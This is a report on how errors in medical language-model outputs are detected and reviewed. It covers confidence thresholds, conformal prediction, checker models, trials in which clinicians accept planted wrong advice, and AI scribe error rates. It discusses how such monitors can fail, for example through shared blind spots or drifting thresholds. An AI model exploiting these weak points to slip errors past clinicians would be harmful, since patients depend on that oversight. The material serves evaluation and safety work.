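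Disagreement had helped the physicians find real errors. But in about a quarter of the 50 cases, the physician still disagreed with an answer that had passed the vote. The cases were unusually contentious and only one physician reviewed each, so this figure doesn't show how often agreed answers are wrong in general.

Agreement between two models is more reassuring when they make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 80 of 1,000 outputs wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about six outputs, and disagreement can expose the first model's other 74 errors. If both were trained on the same outdated guideline, they might share 40 errors, and they would agree on many of those, so comparing their outputs would miss them.

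### Conformal prediction and what it guarantees

The signals so far give a score but not a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using past cases with known answers. Machcha and colleagues applied the method to medical exam questions, and a small example shows the steps.

A hospital collects 99 past cases where the right diagnosis is known and a model assigned a probability to each diagnosis on a list. For each case, it subtracts the probability of the right diagnosis from one, so a high result means the model gave the right diagnosis a low probability. The hospital sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85. For each new patient, the system keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

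If the model gives a new patient a 70% chance of pneumonia, 20% of heart failure, 7% of a clot in the lung and 3% of asthma, the system keeps a set of two diagnoses, pneumonia and heart failure. A clinic could send cases with more than one remaining diagnosis, like this one, to a doctor and release those with only one. In experiments by Machcha and colleagues, accuracy was generally lower when the set was larger, though GPT-4.1 was an exception in some settings.

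The set is guaranteed to contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, on average, if new patients come from the same population as the past cases. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

However, the guarantee doesn't apply to each group of patients separately. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 93% of 900 adults and 63% of 100 children, the overall figure is still 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases with only one diagnosis left, which are the ones the clinic would release unread. The method also doesn't account for the harm of missing a diagnosis. It dropped the clot in the lung at 7%, which most doctors would want to rule out.

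A summary has no fixed list of possible answers, so researchers have had to adapt the method. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose which sentences a clinician should check. A language model scores how well the source supports each sentence, and the system flags those that score below a threshold. It sets the threshold so that no more than 15% of summaries should contain an unflagged invented sentence.

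In tests on five kinds of medical documents, the system flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the inventions. It missed at least one invention in 6% to 13% of summaries, which was within the target. When Bedi and colleagues used the same kind of guarantee to reject whole summaries instead, they had to reject 28% to 84% of them, including many without inventions. For long text, it is more efficient to direct a clinician to particular sentences.

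Checking for omissions required much more reading. The system marks source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary, with a target of missing no more than 15% of true omissions on average. It marked 29% of the source for conversations between doctors and patients. For one hospital's discharge records, it marked 236 of about 359 sentences on average. It still missed at least one omission in most of the long documents, because the target limits the average share missed and doesn't require the system to catch every omission in a summary.

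The guarantee also depends on who defines an error. Bedi and colleagues used labels from GPT-5. When two clinicians relabelled a small sample of visit notes, the share of omissions left unmarked was 6.7% according to one clinician and 21% according to the other.

### Checkers that read the source

A separate program can compare an output with the patient's record and decide whether a clinician needs to see it. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes one for summaries of hospital stays. The program splits a summary into short statements and retrieves the most relevant facts from the record for each. A language model then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube. The program labelled this statement as not supported because, according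 to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this kind of fact-checking.

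That comparison probably favors the program. Its figure measures agreement with a consensus, while the clinicians' figure measures agreement with each other, and one clinician would normally agree more with a consensus than with a single colleague. The two percentages also come from different ways of splitting the text. When both used short claims, the figures were almost equal, at 88.8% and 88.5%. Most statements in these summaries were also supported, which makes high agreement easier to reach. On statements that at least one clinician had marked as unsupported, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time.

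VeriFact can't detect omissions, because it checks only what the text contains. It also treats the record as true, so a wrong diagnosis that staff have copied from note to note counts as support for the same mistake in a summary.

MedVAL, which Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, directly assigns each output a level of review. Level 1 (no risk) needs no expert review, level 2 (low risk) makes review optional, level 3 (moderate risk) requires review, and level 4 (high risk) requires an expert to rewrite the text. The method trains a language model to make these judgements using examples with deliberately added errors, so training needs no physician labels.

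Twelve physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks, including answers about medicines, summaries of X-ray reports and Spanish translations of hospital records. Aali and colleagues report that the best model reached an F1 of only 59% when choosing among the four levels. F1 combines the share of true cases a checker finds with the share of its flags that are right. Separating safe outputs (levels 1 and 2) from unsafe ones (levels 3 and 4) was easier. Two MedVAL models combined flagged 87% of the unsafe outputs and passed 82% of the safe ones.

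If those rates held for the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example, and all 80 errors were serious enough to count as unsafe, the checker would flag about 70 of the errors along with 170 sound outputs. A clinician who read all 240 and caught 70% of the errors in them would leave 31 of the 80 errors uncaught, compared with 45 when she read the 200 least confident outputs. But about seven in ten flags would be false alarms, and a reviewer who sees that many may start to dismiss the flags.

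Performance could also be worse in real use than in the test. To get a range of risk levels, the researchers had told a model to add errors to about three quarters of the outputs. Mistakes that a model makes unprompted may be harder to spot.

A newer checker, described in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), labels medical responses as safe or unsafe and gives a reason. Its developers tested it on 14,588 responses in matched pairs, one safe and one unsafe. The tests covered patient safety, compliance with professional rules, and ethics. Across 11 sets of tests, the smallest version had an average F1 of 82.3% and the largest 87.4%.

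The average obscures a serious weakness in the largest version, which scored 59.1% on harmful drug interactions and 63.1% on drugs that a patient's condition rules out. No system in the comparison, including much larger general models, scored above 67% on either task. A clinic that wanted to release prescriptions without a clinician reading them would need these checks to work. A conventional drug-interaction database may be a better safeguard, as long as the patient's medication list is complete.

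### Taking the clinician into account

A low confidence score isn't always a good reason to refer a case to a doctor, because the doctor may find it just as hard. If a model is right 70% of the time on one kind of case and doctors are right 60% of the time, referring those cases makes the results worse. If the model is right 90% of the time on another kind and doctors are right 97% of the time, referring them improves the results, even though the model is more confident on these cases than on the first kind.

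Researchers developed methods for deciding which cases to pass to a clinician, called learning to defer, before language models became common in clinics. The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which researchers at Google published in 2023 for software that reads medical images. CoDoC learned from past cases that recorded the software's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome. It found the range of scores in which clinicians were right more often than the software, and passed new cases in that range to clinicians. On past mammograms from the United Kingdom, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two clinicians, without missing more cancers.

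CoDoC suited a task with a yes-or-no answer that could later be confirmed. A chart summary has no single correct answer, and hospitals seldom record whether a given summary was right, so later work on language models has had to use other evidence about clinicians, such as their ratings.

In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that staff at an academic medical centre use inside the electronic record. Users can rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict a thumbs down before the language model answers, using the question's text, the user's profession and department, and which language model would respond.

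They had 878 usable ratings from about 75,000 interactions. Over 19 weeks of new questions, the predictor reached an AUC of 0.719. With the question text alone it reached only 0.618, so it helped considerably to know who was asking. How useful the predictor is depends on the threshold:

| Setting | Questions flagged, of 427 | Rejected answers caught, of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 22 |
| Middle | 263 | 138 |
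| Lenient | 415 | 167 |

The strict setting is nearly always right when it flags an output, but it misses 146 rejections. The lenient setting catches almost all rejections because it flags almost every output. Unell and colleagues suggest using the strict setting to withhold answers and the lenient one to trigger a further automatic check, which costs less than a clinician's time.

A rejected answer isn't necessarily wrong. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians' comments mentioned false information and missing details, but the two groups also asked for different things and may have expected different levels of detail. Clinicians may also give a thumbs up to an answer whose error they didn't notice, which trains the predictor to treat similar questions as safe. The predictor is therefore better at identifying answers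 that clinicians will dislike than errors they will miss.

### Confident errors, missing facts and drifting thresholds

In the example of 1,000 outputs, 30 errors were among the 800 outputs with the highest confidence. If a model has learned an outdated dose, it may assign that dose a high probability, output a high confidence rating for it and repeat it ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy is then zero, the same as for a correct answer.

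A checking model can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same error itself. Bedi and colleagues tested this by adding errors to the labels that their system used to set its threshold. When the false labels matched the checking model's mistakes, the share of discharge summaries with a fabrication that the system didn't flag rose to 27%, well above the 15% target. Labels from clinicians would avoid this problem but take more of their time.

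A fact missing from the input is even harder to detect. In the earlier lisinopril case, if the potassium result is in a scanned letter, the model treats the request as an ordinary renewal, and so does any checker that reads the same record. Ideally, the model would detect that it has no recent potassium result and stop.

Machcha and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer when a question lacks necessary information. They removed details needed for the answer from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human annotators reviewed a sample and judged that abstaining was right in 78% of cases. The model abstained in only 13% of those cases. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71% of the time, so its main problem was answering too readily.

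Offering an option to abstain also raised the models' measured uncertainty more than removing essential details did. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. The tests used exam questions and models such as GPT-4.1, so newer models may do better. Until a clinic has tested its own model, a fixed rule is a safer way to check for facts the clinic knows are essential. For example, the software could block a lisinopril renewal unless it finds a potassium result from the past year.

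Even a good threshold can stop working. Suppose a clinic sends every output with a confidence below 0.8 to a doctor, which at first means 200 in 1,000. The vendor then updates the model, and the new version gives higher scores to right and wrong answers alike, so only 60 in 1,000 fall below 0.8. The shorter list can look like an improvement, but wrong answers that the doctor would have reviewed before may now skip review. A threshold can also stop working when the patients change, for instance when a clinic that set it on adults starts to treat children.

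Bedi and colleagues found that their thresholds were less reliable on other kinds of documents or documents of a different length. They recommend resetting the thresholds with local examples in each new setting. At their chosen level of risk, the method for omissions needs at least 19 labelled documents, and more documents reduce the amount of text it marks. Unell and colleagues retrained their predictor every week as new ratings came in.

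A clinic can watch for sudden changes in the share of outputs it escalates, but a steady share doesn't prove that the signal still identifies the errors. A clinician has to check some of the released outputs to find out. In the example, a random sample of 100 of the 800 released outputs should contain about four errors. If the clinician finds ten, the threshold has probably stopped working, and the clinic should review more outputs until it has set a new one.

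## How well do clinicians catch a model's diagnostic errors, and what helps?

Every method for picking out doubtful outputs relies on a clinician to decide whether those outputs are right. She can't check a diagnosis against a recording, and it may take days to learn the right answer. Researchers can measure how well clinicians catch diagnostic errors by choosing cases with a confirmed answer and giving clinicians wrong advice on some of them. In these experiments, clinicians accept many of the errors, including some they would have avoided working alone.

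### Experiments with wrong advice

One of the most direct tests with a language model was *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written vignettes, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional reference sources.

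The researchers randomly split the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received the model's six recommendations unchanged. The other group received the same recommendations, but the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of them. Three physicians who didn't know which advice each participant had received then graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

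Physicians given unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because both groups saw the same advice on three of the six cases. If both groups averaged 84.9% on those three, the group with flawed advice must have averaged about 62% on the other three to score 73.3% overall.

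However, the trial had no group that worked without the model, so part of the gap may exist because correct advice helped one group, rather than because wrong advice harmed the other. For example, a physician who wouldn't have thought of a rare disease on her own would also miss it with wrong advice, while a colleague in the other group would get the answer from ChatGPT. The trial therefore shows that trained physicians don't reliably correct wrong recommendations, but not that they would have done better alone.

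In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) could compare assisted and unassisted answers. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The paper calls the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

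The researchers had edited the recommendations so that they got worse in steps. They were 90% correct for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and all wrong for the last ten. In that last block, the picture of the heart sound on the screen came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra hint that the system had broken down.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they rejected the advice. They therefore caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random.

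Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation. The accuracy of these first answers stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. People changed correct answers after seeing the wrong advice. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed.

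Clinicians deferred to wrong advice before language models arrived. In the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions made both beginners and very experienced radiologists less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that moderately experienced readers did little better than beginners, with their accuracy falling from 81.3% to 24.8%. It also notes that the AI was simulated, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they use a real product.

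Clinicians may defer to people as well as to machines. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), researchers gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly worse regardless of the label.

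### What the low rates in pathology count

Two pathology studies from 2026 report much smaller numbers. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that reads microscope slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without the model's prediction, four weeks apart, which produced 5,264 pairs of readings.

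Accuracy rose from 83.2% without the model to 91.7% with it. In only 12 of the 5,264 pairs, or 0.2%, did a pathologist who had been right alone adopt a wrong prediction. That is a reassuring figure, but in most of those pairs there was no error to adopt, because the model was wrong in only 120 of them. The same results give very different rates depending on the denominator:

| What the rate measures | Count | Rate |
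|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost to a wrong prediction, among all readings with the model | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| The same, among readings where the model was wrong | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| The same, among readings where the model was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone | 12 of at most 39 | At least 31% |
| Final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |
| Final diagnosis was correct although the model was wrong (catch rate) | 26 of 120 | 22% |

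The 39 in the third row is the 120 readings minus the 81 in which the pathologist, working alone, had already given a wrong diagnosis. Pathologists were therefore initially right in at most 39 readings, and the model's error led them to abandon the correct diagnosis in nearly a third of those, possibly more.

A hospital can use the 0.2% to estimate how much of this harm to expect from this particular model. If the model made four times as many wrong predictions and the pathologists behaved exactly as before, the figure would rise to about 0.9%. The catch rate measures how well the reviewers detect the model's errors, and it is the value to use for *s* in the expected-harm rule. The pathologists caught about one in five errors, so a manager who read the 0.2% as the share of errors they missed would greatly overestimate how well review works.

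In most of those 93 readings, the pathologist had made a mistake on the same case without any help, so the 77.5% doesn't show that pathologists simply copy the model. The slides were probably hard for both people and software. Review adds little protection against errors that the reviewer would make too.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. This estimate matters because some DNA tests can give a false negative when fewer than 25% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. The participants assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with a prediction from a working AI model. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

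In 38 of the 560 assisted readings, or 7%, a participant changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. The 560 include readings where the prediction was right, so the rate among readings with a wrong prediction must be higher than 7%. In another 29 readings, a participant corrected a wrong answer after seeing a right prediction. Following the model's advice thus moved slightly more readings to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side. Even so, participants' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the model.

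### Why the errors get through

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by putting a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Participants gave up a right answer for a wrong prediction 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, though such small counts could easily hide a difference. But in those readings, their estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Participants also moved closer to the prediction under time pressure, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely.

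Clinicians may also doubt themselves before they doubt the system. In the heart-sound study, participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, even though only the system's performance was getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% may have led people to question their own judgement when they disagreed with the system. Such self-doubt would be reasonable if the system really were 96% accurate.

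Even specialists can miss an error in a plausible argument. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios. The surgeons then saw experts' reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable. On the five most important criteria, they changed 10.16% from favourable to unfavourable. The surgeons could evidently recognise these faults, but they needed something to compare the answers with.

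In practice, clinicians may only be able to check a model's output against what happens to the patient, and they don't always learn from that. In a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health*, covered by Digital Health Insights, physicians decided whether to give an invented treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and didn't work for anyone in another. The physicians relied on the classification in both experiments, and in the second they didn't realise that the treatment was useless.

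Experience does not always protect clinicians from a model's errors. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners in the mammography experiment, and pathology staff with more years of practice relied less on the AI in the tumour-cell study. In the heart-sound study, experience made no difference. Roy and colleagues also cite older research on computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six strongest. Strong readers can lose more overall even if they are harder to mislead on any one case, because they get more cases right without help.

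Qazi's team considered further causes when planning their 2025 trial. Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial, mentions fatigue during long shifts, a preference for efficiency over thoroughness, and diffusion of responsibility, where each party assumes another has done the checking. These hypotheses are sensible, but a single 75-minute session can't show the effects of fatigue late in a long shift.

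### Planted errors and ordinary practice

Researchers plant errors because real ones are scarce. Guo and colleagues used a real model's mistakes and got only 120 from more than 5,000 readings. At that rate, a physician reviewing six vignettes in a trial would rarely see one. Planting errors solves this problem, but it changes the conditions, which could make clinicians look better or worse at catching errors than they are at work.

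Errors are far more common in the experiments than in a clinic. In Qazi's 2025 trial, half of the recommendations in the group given flawed recommendations were meant to be wrong. A physician who has just seen two bad recommendations has much more reason to suspect the next one than a physician whose model was right on the last fifty patients, so catch rates in a clinic could be lower than in the trials.

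In an experiment, a physician working from a written vignette can't examine the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague, and no patient suffers if she is careless. In a hospital, a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia often comes to light when the antibiotics don't work. An experiment that ends with the written answer counts such an error as missed, although the error might have done only limited harm in practice.

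The planted errors may also differ from the ones models make on their own. Researchers choose how subtle to make each error, and that choice largely determines how many participants notice it. A catch rate for one set of planted errors is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another set, or for a model's natural mistakes. Such trials are better suited to comparing two ways of presenting the same advice, because both groups face the same errors under the same conditions.

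Evidence from ordinary care is limited and mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a wrong reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. Clinicians rejected most of the wrong readings, but the study shows that such errors can still affect patients in ordinary care.

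*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a randomised trial with real consultations. Software did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. The notes also showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans.

This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show how often doctors caught the chatbot's errors. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly right, doctors who accepted all of them would write much the same notes as doctors who worked alone. This test could hardly detect a few adopted errors among hundreds of ordinary notes.

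### Training, answering first and explanations

Training is the easiest remedy for a hospital to buy. All the physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong recommendations still had a large effect on them. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. A hospital that offers a similar course still has to assume that its doctors will accept many wrong recommendations.

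Another idea, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. A doctor who has already decided that a heart sound is normal should notice when the model disagrees, and look for the reason. Answering first did not improve results in the heart-sound study. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, a gap of this size in one block could be chance, so it is not good evidence that answering first did harm.

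Other research favours having clinicians form their own judgement before they see an AI's suggestion. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw the suggestion first were noticeably more likely to defer to it. The effect was particularly strong when physicians started with a language model's explanation.

The two results may differ because of the task. Participants in the heart-sound study rated their own skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5 on average, and people easily abandon a first answer they barely believe. Schlicker and colleagues still think answering first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes more time per case.

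Explaining a model's predictions, which might show clinicians where a wrong answer came from, did not significantly improve their accuracy in a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the researchers gave clinicians predictions from a model deliberately biased to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% with the predictions alone and was 63.9% when each came with an explanation.

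The form of the model's explanation seems to matter. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 real cases with help from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most. They were more likely to follow incorrect advice when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses.

One possible reason is that step-by-step reasoning contains claims a radiologist can check against the scan. If the reasoning relies on a mass in the left lung and she sees no mass, she has found the error. A list of five diagnoses gives her less to check, and it may make a wrong first choice look as if the model had weighed it against the alternatives. But the scan won't reveal every error in the reasoning. The model may identify a mass correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. A physician reading a summary of someone else's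 examination also has less evidence to check the reasoning against than a radiologist looking at the scan.

### A warning on the doubtful cases

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more targeted remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

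One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give physicians a realistic idea of how often the model is right. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, both based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points.

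The physicians got both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light is the more likely cause, because the benchmark figure is the same for every patient and doesn't help physicians tell which recommendation to doubt. The figure could even do harm, if Schlicker and colleagues are right that an advertised accuracy of 96% made people trust a failing system.

Planted errors probably make the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. Three other models have a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher inserted, but they may make some of the same mistakes as ChatGPT, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would be a harder and more useful test.

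The remedies differ in where they ask the clinician to spend her attention:

| Remedy | Result with wrong advice | Where the extra scrutiny goes |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-hour course | Large effect of errors remained | Every case |
| Answering first | No improvement with heart sounds | Every case |
| Benchmark accuracy | Tested only together with the traffic light | Every case |
| Explanations | No significant gain in Jabbour's experiment; step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most | Every case, though a faulty step can expose a doubtful one |
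| Traffic light | 7.6 points higher, together with the benchmark figure | Doubtful cases |

Clinicians can also reject good advice, so more scrutiny everywhere may not be safer. The model in the lung study was right in 97.7% of readings, while the pathologists who used it were right in 91.7%. More than 300 of their mistakes occurred when the model was correct, compared with 94 when it was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, but it also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it make an error.

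An invented example shows how this affects the choice of remedy. A model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 25 are wrong, and a doctor catches five of the errors. A warning to distrust the model raises her catch rate from 20% to 60%, so she catches ten more. But if the warning also makes her reject 2% of the 975 correct recommendations, she adds about 20 new mistakes.

Now suppose that a signal flags 100 recommendations, 15 of them wrong, and she becomes more suspicious only of the flagged ones. She catches nine of the 15 flagged errors and two of the ten unflagged ones, for a total of 11, which is six more than before. She also rejects about two of the 85 correct recommendations that were flagged.

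| Where the doctor becomes more suspicious | Extra errors caught | Correct recommendations newly rejected | Change in total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 recommendations | 10 | About 20 | About 10 more |
| The 100 flagged ones | 6 | About 2 | About 4 fewer |

General suspicion would work better with a less accurate model. If 300 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same rise in the catch rate would mean that doctors caught 120 more errors and wrongly rejected only 14 more correct recommendations. Whether a hospital should tell its doctors to be more sceptical therefore depends on how often its model is wrong, which is one reason to measure the error rate locally.

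Neither kind of remedy is well suited to a model that gets worse on all kinds of cases. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than doctors to notice such a decline, because they can monitor the model. A hospital that compared 1,000 predictions with confirmed diagnoses would easily detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 60%, which most participants in the heart-sound study did not report.

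Doctors who learn that a traffic light's red cases contain most of the errors will probably spend less time on the green ones, which contain the mistakes that all the models share. The nudge trial's abstract gives only a single average score, which can't show whether this happened. A hospital that introduces such a signal could test for this by planting a few errors in simulated green-light cases and counting how many its doctors catch.

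## How well does review work for notes and messages?

The physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial had more than twelve minutes for each diagnosis. A doctor who signs twenty visit notes and answers thirty messages in a day has far less time for each. But she was at the visit, so she can compare the note with what she remembers.

### Errors in visit notes

Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes and found at least one error in 177 of 565 notes (31.3%). They counted an error only if it survived review by AI models told to refute it wherever they defensibly could. A physician on the team then checked 21 of those that survived and agreed that 20 were errors. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, which probably raised the error rate. The rate falls to 24.8% excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented.

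About a third of the findings were altered facts, 29% were additions and 23% were omissions. By topic, the largest group was allergies and medicines. One note halved a paracetamol dose, and another replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who later relied on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

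Similar mistakes occur in ordinary care. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the patient body Healthwatch England found scribes mistranscribing drug names and diagnoses. None of the 27 scribes in use is regulated as a medical device.

Some published rates look much lower because they count sentences instead of notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, who found inventions in 1.47% of sentences and judged 44% of them significant. If inventions occur independently, a 20-sentence note has about a one in four chance of containing one and a one in eight chance of containing a significant one. These chances are fairly close to the rates other researchers find when they count whole notes.

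### What doctors catch

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a children's emergency department that compared a language model's drafts of discharge documents with the versions doctors signed. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%).

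The doctor can see both kinds of error in the text. An unsupported addition probably stands out because it describes something she doesn't remember. A wrongly expanded abbreviation appears where she expects a medical term and may fit the sentence well, so she may miss it if she is in a hurry. For example, "OD" can mean "once daily" or "overdose".

The missed errors seem to have done little damage in this trial. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records as seriously consequential, with or without the model. However, the sample was only 58 documents, so the true rate of serious errors could be up to about 5%.

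Doctors can't catch some errors even if they read every line of a note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes, such as leaving out part of what a patient had said. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language knows only what the interpreter told her, so the note matches her memory of the visit. To find the mistake, someone who understands both languages would have to go back to the recording.

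### How much time scribes save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), led by Paul Lukac at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), is the largest of the randomised trials here. It assigned 238 physicians to use the AI scribe Nabla, Microsoft's scribe DAX, or their usual way of writing notes. Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference.

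UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that average time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and by 18 seconds in the control group, so the scribe saved about 23 seconds per note. But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the entire saving came from those visits, the scribe saved about 78 seconds per note it drafted.

Other studies suggest savings of a similar size:

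| Study | Clinicians or visits | Time saved with a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial | 238 physicians | 23 seconds per note with Nabla, no significant saving with DAX |
| University of Wisconsin trial | 66 clinicians | About 20 minutes per eight-hour day |
| Emergency department cohort | 10,336 visits | 73 seconds per visit |
| Comparison of users and non-users | 3,442 physicians | About 12 seconds per visit |

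The Wisconsin figure is from *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026). The last two rows are from *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* and *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*. Neither of those two studies randomised clinicians, so the savings in those rows may partly reflect which clinicians chose to use a scribe.

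These savings already account for the time clinicians spent checking the notes, which may not have been much. If a Wisconsin clinician with twenty visits a day spent one more minute checking each note, that would cancel the 20 minutes saved. The UCLA team also measured errors by asking physicians, who said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", but physicians can report only the errors they notice.

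The main benefit of AI scribes may be less exhaustion rather than saved time. Work exhaustion fell in the Wisconsin trial, and there were signs that it also fell at UCLA. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, Rebecca Mishuris, who led a study of more than 8,000 clinicians, says the modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain lower burnout. Doctors may find correcting a note less tiring than writing one. If so, a hospital could use some of the saved time for closer checking and still keep part of the benefit. Too much checking, however, would also be tiring.

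### Drafted replies to patients

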